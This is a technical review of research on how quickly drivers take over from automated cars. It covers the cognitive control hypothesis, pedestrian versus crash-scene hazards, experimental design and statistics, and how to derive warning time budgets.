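Looming is central to the cognitive control hypothesis, a broader theory of distraction that Engstrom, Markkula and Victor (2017) set out in *Effects of cognitive load on driving performance*, along with a review of earlier experiments. The hypothesis is that mental load harms the parts of driving that depend on cognitive control but spares the automatic ones. Cognitive control is the effortful thinking that people need for tasks that are new to them or whose right answer varies.

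The 2018 paper defines a response as automatic when a person has practised it often and the same signal has nearly always required it. This avoids the circularity of defining automatic responses as those unharmed by load. Rapid looming meets the standard, but brake lights don't because drivers often see them without needing to respond. A talking driver should therefore be slower to respond to brake lights but not to looming.

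The hypothesis predicts that conversation does not delay the driver's response when a car brakes close ahead, because looming becomes strong almost at once. It predicts a delay when the gap is longer, because an undistracted driver can respond to the brake lights while a distracted one has to wait for looming.

At a crash scene, a late request should again make the driver brake automatically. With an early request, the driver has to choose between stopping and changing lane, and check whether the next lane is free. Conversation should delay that choice, even if the driver's hands reach the wheel on time.

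A pedestrian who suddenly appears just ahead should also produce automatic braking. But one who steps out far ahead and then stops leaves the driver to judge whether he will stay, walk on or turn back. There is no practised answer, so this is where conversation should do most harm. An experiment can test the prediction by comparing the delay from talking in the two events:

(pedestrian with talking − pedestrian without) − (crash scene with talking − crash scene without)

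If judging the pedestrian needs more cognitive control than choosing a lane, the result should be above zero when drivers have several seconds and close to zero when both hazards appear at the last moment. The hypothesis doesn't specify how much control each decision needs, so a result near zero when drivers have several seconds wouldn't refute it. The slight evidence of a task effect in the Villanova takeover times came from the crash scene, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

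### Braking, anticipating and changing lanes under load

Most support for the hypothesis comes from manual driving. Engström and colleagues review several experiments, all from 2018 or earlier. In a simulator study by Muttart and colleagues, the car ahead braked with its brake lights switched off, and mental load made no difference unless something further up the road had given drivers a clue. Baumann and colleagues hid an obstacle behind a bend. Load slowed drivers who had passed a warning sign but not those who could respond only to the obstacle itself. In both studies, load seems to have removed the benefit of anticipating the hazard.

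In the study most relevant to pedestrians, Mantzke and Keinath found that mental load slowed people's responses in a detection task, an artificial test of responding to a simple signal while driving, but not their responses to pedestrians who appeared suddenly. This fits the prediction for a last-second pedestrian, but the study did not test the prediction for a distant one.

*Effects of cognitive tasks on car drivers' behaviors and physiological responses* (Nilsson, 2022) found the same split in a simulator. Mental tasks impaired driving that needed cognitive control, such as at intersections, but not braking for a looming car ahead. Sun and He's 2025 experiment extends this to Level 2 automated driving, where load delayed drivers' preparation for foreseeable hazards.

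The gap to the car ahead offers a more quantitative test. Engström and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of ten conditions from six experiments on manual driving, with tasks that included phone conversations and memory tests. It related response time to headway, the time a car needs to cover the gap to the car ahead. These were the fitted lines, in milliseconds:

no task: 445 × headway + 286

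mental load: 882 × headway − 112

Converted to seconds, they give:

| Headway (s) | No task | Mental load | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.65 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 2.53 | 0.91 |

The Leeds drivers followed the car ahead at a headway of 0.8 seconds. The older data predict no harm from a mental task at that distance, and Goodridge and colleagues found none. The lack of an effect may therefore be due more to the short gap than to the 2-back task.

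The lines are based on only ten conditions, and Engström had to estimate some of the headways. In several experiments, researchers also told drivers to brake as soon as the car ahead did, an unusual task that should itself be vulnerable to load. The long delays may also be less dangerous than they look. At 85 km/h and a headway of three seconds, a driver has about 5.4 seconds before hitting a car that brakes at half the acceleration of gravity, so losing 0.9 seconds leaves her more time to react than it would leave a driver following more closely.

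The evidence on steering is mixed. Ayoub and colleagues report that some takeover studies found mental load slowed steering but not braking, as the hypothesis predicts. In Choi's 2020 experiment, drivers under load took longer to cross into the next lane after they started to steer. But Goodridge and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Wu and colleagues in which load affected neither when drivers started to steer around a vehicle nor how steadily they steered afterwards.

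Two recent results fit the hypothesis poorly. In Hwang's study, drivers braked about a tenth of a second later when they were doing a demanding spoken task, although the hazards were sudden and close and should have made them brake automatically. One possible reason is that each driver met such a hazard several times, a minute or two apart. They may have been waiting for the next one, and waiting for something takes cognitive control.

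In the Leeds study, mental load had no clear effect on how quickly drivers moved their hands to the wheel, which is harder to explain. Few drivers have practised responding to a takeover tone, an artificial signal much like the one in a detection task, so under the hypothesis mental load should have slowed them. Twenty takeovers may have been enough practice, or the delay may have been too small to detect. Either way, the hypothesis needs a better account of the takeover request before anyone can apply it to takeovers with confidence.

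Nilsson notes that studies of everyday driving typically find no increase in crashes during phone conversations, and that several find a decrease. These findings are consistent with drivers responding automatically in most emergencies, but they don't prove it, because talking may also keep drivers alert or stop them from texting, and drivers may choose quiet moments to make calls.

### How evidence builds up to a response

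Engström and colleagues turned the hypothesis into a simulation. In their model, evidence that the driver should brake builds up over time, and she brakes when it reaches a fixed threshold. It builds up at this rate:

rate = (weight × looming) + (weight × brake lights) + attention + random noise

Through practice, drivers learn to respond strongly to looming (the car ahead appearing larger as they close in on it) and only weakly to brake lights. Attention strengthens the response to brake lights, but only if the driver has no other mentally demanding task.

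Looming is the rate at which the image of the car ahead grows, so adding it up over time gives the total growth. In effect, a distracted driver in this model brakes once the image has widened by a certain amount. Suppose, using invented values, that this amount is half a degree and that an attentive driver would brake 1.2 seconds after seeing the brake lights even without any looming. Both cars are travelling at 85 km/h when the front car starts to brake at half the acceleration of gravity. With a headway of one second, the attentive driver brakes after 0.7 seconds and the distracted driver after 1.0. With a headway of three seconds, they brake after 1.1 and 2.7 seconds. The delay caused by distraction grows from 0.3 to 1.6 seconds, even though the driver and the distraction are the same.

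The paper's model is meant to reproduce only the general pattern of the older experiments. A model with adjustable weights can fit many patterns, so reproducing this one is modest support. Data from real roads are also consistent with the underlying idea. *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control* (2017) cites analyses of real crashes and near-crashes showing that when drivers began to brake, and how quickly they braked harder, depended strongly on how the vehicles were moving, which a fixed reaction time can't explain.

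Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers' Takeover from Conditional Automation*, applied the approach to takeovers with time budgets of three, six and nine seconds. The vehicle ahead either slowed down or was already stationary when it suddenly came into view. In this model, the evidence threshold falls as time passes, so a driver under pressure acts on less evidence. The model predicts both when the driver will respond and whether she will brake or steer.

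### Surprise, and the reaction time to "a pedestrian"

Surprise-based accounts add the driver's expectations. A driver behind a car that is slowing for a junction expects its image to grow, and has no reason to brake harder unless it grows faster than she expected. In *A quantitative driver model of pre-crash brake onset and control*, the evidence that builds up is the prediction error, which is the difference between the looming a driver sees and the looming she expects. When this idea is extended to other hazards, a driver starts to form a response when the scene departs from what she expected, and acts once enough evidence of the departure has built up.

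There may be no single moment at which a pedestrian becomes a clear hazard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver needs one unit of evidence and then 0.6 seconds to move her foot. If a child runs out from between parked cars, evidence might arrive at four units per second, and she brakes after 0.85 seconds. If a man walks slowly off the kerb, evidence might arrive at a rate that starts at zero and rises by one unit per second every second. She then has one unit after 1.4 seconds and brakes after 2.0 seconds, although she is just as alert as in the first case.

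The driver's expectations can change the result just as much. If the pedestrian was looking at his phone as he walked towards the kerb, she might have started to brake before he stepped off, which would make her reaction time negative. If a takeover request had just sounded, she would be expecting trouble and might need less evidence before responding. Being on a phone call could slow her response by keeping her from forming an expectation, but only if the pedestrian had given some clue to what he was about to do.

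A reported reaction time to a pedestrian is incomplete without the pedestrian's path and speed, the car's speed, and how long the pedestrian was in view. A time measured with a child who runs into the road can't be used for a man who steps into the lane and stops.

### Moving and stationary hazards compared

Few experiments compare moving and stationary hazards directly. *Effect of Obstacle Type and Cognitive Task on Situation* (2023) comes closest to separating the effect of movement from that of danger. In a simulated Level 3 car, 88 people each had to react to four obstacles that varied in movement and danger, and half of the participants also did a spoken mental task. Whether an obstacle moved affected response time, situation awareness and how dangerous the obstacle seemed. Movement may therefore have changed response times partly by changing how dangerous an obstacle seemed, even though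 the design varied movement and danger separately.

Other comparisons suggest that drivers respond sooner when an event seems urgent. Soares and colleagues describe an experiment by Vogelpohl and colleagues in which drivers looked at the road and took hold of the wheel sooner for urgent roadworks than for missing lane markings, which were designed as a low-urgency event. Neither hazard moved. According to Ayoub and colleagues, Du and colleagues found in another experiment that drivers took over sooner when they had to change lane than when they had to stay in lane, and suggested that the lane-change scenes looked more urgent and offered more cues. A more complicated manoeuvre therefore does not always mean a slower first input.

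Response times can also vary widely within one type of hazard. In Peng's experiment, they differed by almost a second when the same car ahead braked at two different rates. If response times to a pedestrian and a wreck differed by that much, it would be weak evidence that the type of hazard matters, unless the experimenter had matched the time budgets and the way the hazards came into view.

### Does it matter that the hazard is a person?

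The April Villanova paper suggests that the emotional salience of a pedestrian helps explain the slower takeovers. A driver might hesitate when a mistake could kill someone. But a person in danger may also attract attention sooner and make the situation look more urgent, and drivers usually respond faster to urgent scenes. Since emotional salience could explain either slower or faster takeovers, the explanation needs independent evidence, and the Villanova workload ratings provide little.

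Research on emotion and takeovers also offers little evidence about how alarm at the sight of a pedestrian affects takeover time. Ayoub and colleagues cite studies in which drivers' emotions made no difference to takeover time, but those emotions came from what the drivers were doing before the request, not from the hazard.

The other differences between the two Villanova events could have slowed drivers without any help from emotion.

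A cleaner test would replace the pedestrian with an object of the same size that follows the same path at the same speed, such as a wheeled bin that rolls into the lane and stops. If drivers responded later to the person, emotional salience could reasonably explain the delay, but so could an expectation that the person would move again. The experimenter could make the bin equally unpredictable by having it sometimes roll on. The risk of harming a person might also mainly affect what drivers do after their first input. They might brake harder, stop further away or wait longer before moving off, all of which would lengthen execution duration without changing takeover time.

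### Matching the event to the question

Having a car brake close ahead is a good way to measure how fast drivers can brake, but it is a poor test of whether conversation impairs them. The older data suggest that a headway of two or three seconds would be more revealing. A wreck with a free lane beside it would also be more revealing, if the experimenter times the lane change as well as the first movement of the wheel.

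An experiment could test the cognitive control hypothesis with two versions of the same pedestrian hazard. In the first, a pedestrian appears from behind a van two seconds ahead of the car. In the second, he is visible at the kerb, steps out seven seconds ahead and stops. If the hypothesis is correct, conversation should delay evasive action only in the second version. Emotional salience could not easily explain this difference, because the hazard is a person both times.

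A carmaker deciding how much warning to give needs takeover times for the hazards that its cars actually hand over to the driver, including those that drivers find hard to interpret. The many published times for blocked lanes will mislead it if its cars hand over when someone steps into the road, as will times based on pedestrians if most of its handovers are for lane closures.

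## Designing and analysing a fair comparison

Testing whether talking delays drivers more with a pedestrian than at a crash scene requires both hazards, each with and without conversation, and preferably the same drivers throughout. Adding the 2-back task gives the six combinations used at Villanova, where Azimi and colleagues expected mental load to do more harm in the pedestrian event. These combinations were well suited to testing that prediction, but the order of events, the number of takeovers and the logging rate were not.

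### An order for six conditions

Drivers get faster with practice, so a hazard that always comes last has an advantage, as the crash scene did at Villanova. Counterbalancing shares out the advantage by giving different drivers different orders. Six conditions have 720 possible orders, but six well-chosen ones are enough. In this set, P is the pedestrian and C the crash scene:

| Order | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
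|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, no task | C, talking | C, 2-back | P, talking | P, 2-back | C, no task |
| 2 | C, talking | P, talking | P, no task | C, no task | C, 2-back | P, 2-back |
| 3 | P, talking | C, no task | C, talking | P, 2-back | P, no task | C, 2-back |
| 4 | C, no task | P, 2-back | P, talking | C, 2-back | C, talking | P, no task |
| 5 | P, 2-back | C, 2-back | C, no task | P, no task | P, talking | C, talking |
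| 6 | C, 2-back | P, no task | P, 2-back | C, talking | C, no task | P, talking |

The six orders form a balanced Latin square, in which every combination appears once in each position and directly follows each of the others once. The experimenter randomly assigns equal numbers of drivers to the orders, which is possible with 36 or 42 drivers but only approximately with 38.

A small imbalance remains because no combination can follow itself. Three of the five events that come directly before a given crash scene involve pedestrians, compared with two of the five before a given pedestrian event. If a pedestrian leaves drivers more alert than a wreck does, the crash scene still has a slight advantage.

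An experiment can balance the order of its conditions without fully balancing the order of its road scenes. Du, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Psychophysiological responses to takeover requests in conditionally automated driving*, used an eight-by-eight balanced square for the order of memory load, traffic and warning time. But half of their drivers met the eight road scenes in one order and the other half in reverse. Every scene had the same average position, yet a driver's first takeover always involved either cyclists ahead or a police car on the shoulder. The slowness of first-time drivers therefore affected the results for only those two scenes.

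### Requests without a hazard

Counterbalancing doesn't stop drivers from expecting a failure. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) describes a simulator study that used a Latin square to vary which position a dangerous motorcycle occupied among the surrounding vehicles. This kept drivers from learning where the motorcycle would be, but they could still learn to expect a failure because the automation failed in every automated drive.

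Including requests that need no urgent action makes hazards less predictable. At Leeds, six of every ten requests were of this kind. A reasonable plan for the six-condition test is six requests with a hazard and six without, with the automated driving before each request varying from two to five minutes. The harmless requests should be spread evenly over the three tasks, since otherwise drivers would learn to expect a hazard when told to start the 2-back task. Some harmless requests should include a pedestrian who stays on the pavement or a wreck on the hard shoulder, so that drivers can't assume they will have to brake when they see either one.

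Drivers also need a reason to keep doing the assigned task until the takeover request sounds. In a 2020 study, Du and colleagues offered an extra $20 to drivers whose memory-task scores were in the top ten.

### Matching the two hazards

Both hazards should come into view at the same moment and be the same distance ahead when the request sounds. For a seven-second budget at 20 metres per second, that distance is 140 metres. For example, a lorry can travel ahead of the car on a three-lane road, then move left to reveal either a wreck or a pedestrian walking into the lane. The lane to the right stays free in both cases, so drivers have the same choice between stopping and steering round.

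The interval between the request and the hazard's appearance also has to match. *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022) describes how drivers who get the request and the hazard together must use part of the time budget to get their hands and feet into position, while drivers who get the request earlier have already done so when the hazard appears. Two events with equal seven-second budgets could therefore produce different braking times only because one hazard stayed hidden for the first three seconds.

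This interval may also determine whether the time budget affects takeover time. In one of Pipkorn's test-track experiments, the request sounded 9 or 18 seconds before the car would reach an obstacle, which became visible only later. Drivers took about the same time to switch off the automation in both cases, presumably because they were responding to the request and could not yet see the obstacle.

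### One surprise or many measurements

The first hazard in an experiment is the most realistic, but each driver can experience it only once. Later takeovers provide more data, but by then drivers know the procedure and expect to need it. In earlier studies, drivers took over about a second faster after just one previous takeover.

Even practising the controls may help drivers take over faster. Pipkorn describes a 2022 experiment by Rydström and colleagues in San Francisco traffic, where drivers without previous experience or training took significantly longer to take over than those in comparable road studies, and considers the lack of training the likely reason. An experimenter who wants to measure how long drivers take the first time should therefore explain the system and let them try the controls while parked, but not have them rehearse a takeover on the road.

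The six-order plan can provide both kinds of data if the harmless requests start only after the first hazard. With 36 drivers, 18 would then face the pedestrian at their first takeover and 18 would face the crash scene. If individual takeover times have a standard deviation of one second, comparing these two groups can reliably detect a difference of about 0.9 seconds between the events. The first-takeover data would almost certainly miss a 0.2-second effect of talking, because only 12 drivers would be doing each task.

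The later takeovers make the estimated effect of talking more precise. The analysis should include each takeover's position in the sequence and check whether the effect shrinks as drivers gain practice. If it does, the average over all six takeovers understates the effect on an unprepared driver.

### What logging once a second costs

A log that takes one sample a second, as the Villanova one reportedly did, can record a response up to one second late. If responses fall evenly between samples, the average delay is 0.5 seconds and its standard deviation is:

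1 ÷ √12 ≈ 0.29 seconds

Averaging over 38 drivers reduces this random error to 0.29 ÷ √38, or about 0.05 seconds. The error in the difference between two conditions is larger, about 0.07 seconds, because both averages contain some error. A true delay of 0.2 seconds could then be measured as anything from 0.07 to 0.33 seconds, even if drivers were otherwise perfectly consistent.

The average half-second lag does not shrink with more drivers. It cancels out when the experimenter subtracts one condition from another, but it stays in any takeover time quoted on its own. (If the log also records the request at the next sample, the two lags cancel on average, but the random error per takeover rises to 0.41 seconds.)

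Averaging also fails when response times are bunched together. Suppose the request always coincides with a sample, and all drivers respond between 2.1 and 2.7 seconds later without a task and between 2.3 and 2.9 seconds later when talking. Every response is logged as three seconds, so the delay caused by talking is missed. Takeover times usually vary enough between drivers to prevent this, but times for a simple, urgent cue may not.

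Sampling once per second misses a 0.3-second tap on the brake seven times out of ten, and adding more drivers to the study will not recover the missed taps.

Faster logging easily solves these problems. At 100 samples a second, the random error is 0.003 seconds. But one experiment can record different signals at different rates. In *Automation Aftereffects*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2022) recorded vehicle signals at 100 Hz and video at 30 Hz, but give the rate for the dashboard display signals as 0.4 Hz, or once every 2.5 seconds. Readers need to know the rate of the signal used to measure response time, which may not be the fastest one in the paper.

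### Why a few drivers are very slow

Nobody can respond to a request in much less than half a second, but a driver who is confused or looking elsewhere can take ten seconds. Response times therefore have a long tail on the slow side, which pulls the mean above the median.

A shifted log-normal model, which Goodridge and colleagues used for the Leeds data, describes this shape. It splits each time into a minimum that no one can beat and a variable part whose logarithm follows the ordinary bell curve:

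takeover time = minimum + e^(normally distributed value)

In this invented example, drivers take at least 0.5 seconds to resume control. The time beyond that minimum has a median of 1.5 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.6 on the logarithmic scale, and talking lengthens it by 10 per cent.

| | No task (s) | Talking (s) | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2.00 | 2.15 | 0.15 |
| Mean | 2.30 | 2.48 | 0.18 |
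| 85th percentile | 3.29 | 3.57 | 0.28 |
| 95th percentile | 4.52 | 4.93 | 0.40 |

The same 10 per cent slowdown adds 0.15 seconds to a typical driver's response time and 0.40 seconds to a slow driver's. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would not capture this difference, and would also predict that about one driver in 40 responds before the request.

However, the model assumes that talking lengthens quick and slow responses by the same proportion, which may not be true. In a 2020 simulator study, Dinparastdjadid estimated the 15th, 50th and 85th percentiles of takeover time separately and found that the experimental conditions affected them differently. If talking leaves most drivers unaffected but makes a few miss the request for several seconds, a single percentage describes neither group. Experimenters should compare the fitted percentiles with the observed ones and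 report the slow percentiles as well as the average.

### Many takeovers from one driver

Six takeovers from one driver provide less information about drivers in general than one takeover from each of six drivers, because a slow driver tends to be slow every time. If differences between drivers account for 64 per cent of the variation in takeover times and 38 drivers contribute ten takeovers each, the 380 recordings give about as precise an estimate of the average as single takeovers from 56 drivers would.

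A mixed-effects model deals with this by giving each driver a personal baseline. For the six-condition test, it could look like this:

log(takeover time − minimum) = overall average + driver's baseline + task + event + task × event + position + noise

The baseline accounts for some drivers being slower than others overall, but they may also differ in how much a task slows them. A good model lets the task and event effects vary between drivers, as the Leeds model did. Otherwise, a few strongly affected drivers with many takeovers can make an effect look more certain than it is.

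It can be hard to judge from a published paper whether the analysis accounted for repeated takeovers by the same driver. In the 2020 gaze study by Du and colleagues, 102 drivers provided 683 usable takeovers. They blinked less with four seconds' warning than with seven (F(1, 588) = 6.11, p = 0.014). The 588 is the degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information left for estimating the noise. Goodridge and colleagues object that this figure implies over 500 participants, and conclude that the analysis treated repeated takeovers as if they came from different people.

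The objection is reasonable but probably too strong. Du and colleagues used mixed models with drivers as a random effect. A model that gives each driver only a separate baseline can properly have several hundred degrees of freedom when the warning time varies within each driver. Reducing the degrees of freedom from 588 to 101 would, on its own, only raise p from 0.014 to about 0.015. A more serious problem would arise if drivers differed in their response to the shorter warning and the model left this out. It would then have underestimated the noise, and the correct p-value could be much higher.

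Other tests in the same paper provide a partial check by comparing blinking second by second. They have 90 degrees of freedom, which suggests one pair of values for each of 91 drivers. Four seconds after the request, the difference was still very clear (t = 4.51). At three seconds the paper reports p = 0.05, but its t-value of 1.78 corresponds to about 0.08 in a two-sided test. The finding of suppressed blinking therefore seems sound, although the difference was only about one blink in 30 seconds.

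### Significant with the pedestrian, not at the crash scene

Suppose an experiment finds that talking delays drivers by 0.30 seconds with the pedestrian and by 0.15 seconds at the crash scene, each with a standard error of 0.14 seconds. The pedestrian result is significant (p = 0.03) and the crash-scene result isn't (p = 0.28), but these results don't establish that talking matters only with pedestrians.

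But that conclusion is about the difference between the two delays, which is 0.15 seconds. If the two estimates are independent, its standard error is:

√(0.14² + 0.14²) ≈ 0.20 seconds

This gives p = 0.45 and a 95 per cent interval from −0.24 to 0.54 seconds. The data are consistent with talking being equally harmful in both events, or more harmful at the crash scene.

The experimenter can test the interaction directly by calculating the difference between the two delays for each driver and checking whether the average difference is above zero. The task × event term in the mixed model tests the same interaction and also accounts for practice and missing trials. With only one takeover per combination, however, the experimenter can't tell from the model whether a driver's response to talking really depends on the event or the driver just happened to be slow once.

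Whether the triggering event changes the effect of distraction can also depend on the scale of the analysis. Suppose the variable part of the takeover time is one second at the crash scene and two seconds with the pedestrian, and talking lengthens both by 10 per cent. The delay is then 0.1 seconds at the crash scene and 0.2 seconds with the pedestrian, which is an interaction in seconds but not on the logarithmic scale, where equal percentage increases are equal effects. The experimenter should name the scale of the main test before collecting any data, and should convert the model's estimates back to seconds because someone setting a warning time needs them in that unit.

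Interactions are also harder to estimate than simple effects. In the Leeds braking times, the interval for the interaction between the 2-back task and the time budget, converted from logarithms, runs from a 23 per cent decrease in the variable part to a 13 per cent increase, so a modest interaction could exist.

### How many drivers a 0.2-second delay needs

The number of drivers depends on how variable they are, which the experimenter has to assume or measure in a pilot. This example assumes that:

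- drivers' personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.8 seconds;
- one driver's times vary from takeover to takeover with a standard deviation of 0.6 seconds, so that single takeovers by different people vary by one second overall;
- talking delays everyone by the same 0.2 seconds;
- the experimenter wants an 80 per cent chance of a significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold.

When each driver experiences both conditions, the number needed is approximately:

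drivers = 7.85 × variance of one driver's measured effect ÷ 0.2²

With one takeover in each condition, the variance is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, because both takeovers contribute noise. That gives 142 drivers. The same approach gives the other figures:

| Design | Drivers needed |
|---|---|
| Separate groups, one takeover per driver | 786 |
| Same drivers, one takeover with and one without talking | 142 |
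| Same drivers, four takeovers with and four without | 36 |
| Both events, one takeover per combination: average delay from talking | 71 |
| Both events, one takeover per combination: 0.2-second difference between the delays | 283 |

In the same experiment, testing whether talking delays drivers by 0.2 seconds more in one event than in the other takes four times as many people as testing for an average delay of 0.2 seconds. If this interaction is the main question, a laboratory that can test only 36 or 42 drivers should have each driver repeat every combination of task and event several times, although most of the data will then come from practised drivers.

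Repeating takeovers helps less if talking delays some drivers more than others. If that delay varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.3 seconds, the design with four takeovers per condition needs 53 drivers instead of 36. Logging once a second also raises the earlier requirement of 142 drivers to 174.

### What a null result allows

Under the same assumptions, an experiment with 38 drivers and one takeover per condition would have about a 30 per cent chance of detecting a real 0.2-second delay within one event.

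Suppose the experiment finds an average delay of 0.05 seconds, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.23 to 0.33. The experimenter can say that there was no clear delay and that a delay much longer than a third of a second is unlikely. It would be wrong to conclude that conversation does not slow drivers, because the interval includes the 0.2-second delay that the experiment was designed to detect.

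An experimenter who wants to claim that the delay is too small to matter has to set in advance the smallest delay that would matter. If that limit is 0.1 seconds, the whole interval should lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Even if the true delay is zero, an interval that narrow would require about 277 drivers if each completes one takeover per condition, or about 70 if each completes four. The Leeds braking result, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.10 seconds, nearly met that standard.

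### Assisted and automated driving on a test track

A precise simulator result may still be wrong for real roads. Pipkorn distinguishes relative validity, where a simulator shows an effect in the right direction, from absolute validity, where it also gives the right values. Simulators have often shown relative validity without absolute validity. Drivers in a simulator know that they can't be hurt, and a fixed simulator doesn't reproduce the forces they would feel when braking.

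On a test track, drivers feel real motion and researchers can still stage a hazard. In a Swedish experiment that Pipkorn reanalysed, 76 people supervised a nearly perfect assisted-driving system for 30 minutes. The car ahead then changed lanes and revealed a stuffed rubbish bag or an inflatable car. The system gave no takeover request, and 28 per cent of the drivers hit the object. Those who crashed had been looking at the road but had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle. Nearly all the participants showed surprise. Making drivers keep their hands on the wheel did not make them steer sooner.

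Pipkorn then tested automated driving with the same event and a request to take over 9 or 18 seconds before the object, and nobody crashed. Nobody crashed in a comparison group that got no request either, but those drivers were using adaptive cruise control, which regulates only the speed, so they were still steering. The danger seems to come from combining a car that does all the driving with a driver who gets no signal when it can no longer do so.

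In simulator studies of Level 2 automation, an average response time leaves out drivers who never respond. Experimenters should report how many such drivers there were, and should not assume that times measured after a takeover request apply to failures that occur without one.

Pipkorn and colleagues had 17 drivers steer through a zone of traffic cones at about 60 to 70 km/h, both during manual driving and after 4.5 or 14 minutes of automated driving. The request to take over came 9 to 11 seconds before the first cone. No one crashed, and drivers began to steer at about the same time as in manual driving or earlier. Simulator studies had found much worse driving after automation.

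The simulator studies may have exaggerated the problem, but they also typically gave drivers seven seconds or less to respond and presented the hazard together with the request. In the track experiment, the researchers counterbalanced the two automated durations, but every driver had already driven through the cones twice by hand, so practice could have hidden some of the harm from automation. Pipkorn proposes running the same events, with the same timing, in a simulator and on a track, which would show how much the setting matters.

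### Hidden drivers on real roads

Few Level 3 cars are available to experimenters, so many road studies use the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a hidden person drives while the participant believes the car is automated. In the Swedish car, the hidden driver sat in the middle of the back seat with a concealed wheel and pedals. In *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*, Shi (2024) used a similar arrangement to study what people choose to do during an automated ride and how it affects their takeovers.

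The Wizard-of-Oz method exposes drivers to real traffic and consequences, but gives researchers less control. A wizard can't drive identically every time, and researchers can't ethically send a pedestrian into the road. Pipkorn's study on public roads therefore used routine takeover requests without a staged hazard. All 30 drivers switched off the automation within 10 seconds, but they took 15 seconds to watch the road as much as they did in manual driving.

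In Pipkorn's track and road experiments with takeover requests, drivers put their hands on the wheel after 1.2 to 2.2 seconds on average. The Leeds averages of 1.29 and 1.43 seconds fall within that range, which mildly supports using simulator times for this simple movement. Drivers took 2.9 to 4.1 seconds on average to switch off the automation, and the slowest took 11.6 seconds. These times cannot be compared with the Leeds braking times, because the Swedish drivers had to hold down two buttons for 0.6 seconds.

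### Super Cruise and Autopilot in everyday use

Naturalistic studies record people driving as they normally would. For *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer lent 14 people a Cadillac with Super Cruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, for a month each, during 2018 and 2019. The system disengaged itself 265 times in 5,514 miles, or about once every 21 miles. At Leeds, drivers got a request roughly every four miles.

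In the 187 analysable cases, drivers took 2.4 seconds to resume steering if their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it. The difference was significant (p = 0.026) in a model that gave each driver a separate baseline, which mattered because some drivers had no disengagements and one had 52. But drivers chose when to hold the wheel, and may have done so when the road looked difficult and they were already more alert. The 0.6-second difference may therefore reflect more than the time needed to move a hand.

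These events were also less urgent than most simulated ones. In 89 per cent of them, adaptive cruise control kept regulating the speed. Many drivers looked down to see what had happened, and the share of glances at the instrument cluster rose from 8 to 27 per cent. Simulators that sound a request only when a crash is seconds away will therefore tend to give shorter times than ordinary disengagements, even if drivers behave in them exactly as they would on the road.

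In *Takeover Context Matters*, Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023) examined what drivers did after taking over from Super Cruise or Tesla's Autopilot. Sixteen men provided 214 Super Cruise takeovers and 525 Autopilot takeovers, recorded between 2016 and 2021. The researchers grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the next ten seconds. Little happened in 143 of the Super Cruise takeovers and 324 of the Autopilot takeovers. Drivers braked strongly in another 52 with Super Cruise and 119 with Autopilot, often before a motorway exit or slower traffic that they could foresee. Only 7 Super Cruise takeovers and 25 Autopilot takeovers were classed as evasive, at average speeds of 12 mph and 18 mph respectively.

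The drivers usually took over on their own initiative, so the data contain no response times to compare with those from simulators. The data do show that an emergency at full speed, the standard simulator event, is a rare kind of takeover. The larger set of road takeovers that Wang and Zhou analysed in 2026 similarly lacks comparable response times.

Recordings of everyday driving cannot easily replace the pedestrian experiment either. Over 99 per cent of the Super Cruise takeovers and 92 per cent of the Autopilot ones took place on freeways or highways, where people seldom walk into the road. For now, researchers have to compare responses to a pedestrian and a crash scene in simulators and on test tracks with dummies. Road data can mainly show how far the alertness and hand positions of drivers in these experiments differ from those in everyday use.

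## Turning response times into a time budget

Carmakers measure takeover times mainly to decide how early a car must warn its driver. The average time does not settle that, because many drivers are slower than average, and a driver who has only just touched the brake has not yet avoided anything. Getting from measured times to a time budget takes five steps:

1. Choose the share of takeovers that the budget must cover.
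2. Find the takeover time that this share stays within.
3. Add time for the driver to understand the scene.
4. Add the time that the manoeuvre uses up.
5. Convert the total into distance at the car's speed.

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and drivers take an average of 3.0 seconds to resume control, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. These times are close to those in Körber's 2016 experiment. According to Liang and colleagues' table, groups of drivers in that experiment averaged 2.4 to 3.7 seconds, with standard deviations of 0.9 to 1.4 seconds.

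### Covering the slower drivers

If the times follow a log-normal distribution, their logarithms have this standard deviation (σ) and mean (μ):

σ = √ln(1 + (1.5 ÷ 3.0)²) = 0.4724

μ = ln(3.0) − σ² ÷ 2 = 0.9870

The takeover time at any percentile is then:

takeover time = e^(μ + z × σ)

Here z is the number of standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve, which any statistics table gives.

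| Share of takeovers covered | z | Takeover time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.7 |
| 85% | 1.036 | 4.4 |
| 95% | 1.645 | 5.8 |
| 99% | 2.326 | 8.1 |

A budget that allowed only the average of 3.0 seconds for the first input would be too short in 41 per cent of takeovers.

The share of responses that the time budget should cover depends on what happens when the driver is late. With one request a week, a typical driver would be too slow two or three times a year if the budget covers 95 per cent of responses, and about once every two years if it covers 99 per cent. Across 100,000 cars, 99 per cent coverage would result in 52,000 late takeovers a year. That may be tolerable if the car then stops by itself, but not if it drives into a wreck.

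The shape of the curve matters most for the slowest drivers. A normal distribution with the same mean and spread would put the 95th percentile at 5.5 seconds, which is close, but the 99th at 6.5, which is too low. Small samples are a bigger problem. With one takeover each from 38 drivers, as at Villanova, the 95 per cent interval for the 95th percentile would run from about 4.6 to 7.3 seconds. The 99th percentile would be largely guesswork, because there is a two-in-three chance that no driver in the sample would be that slow.

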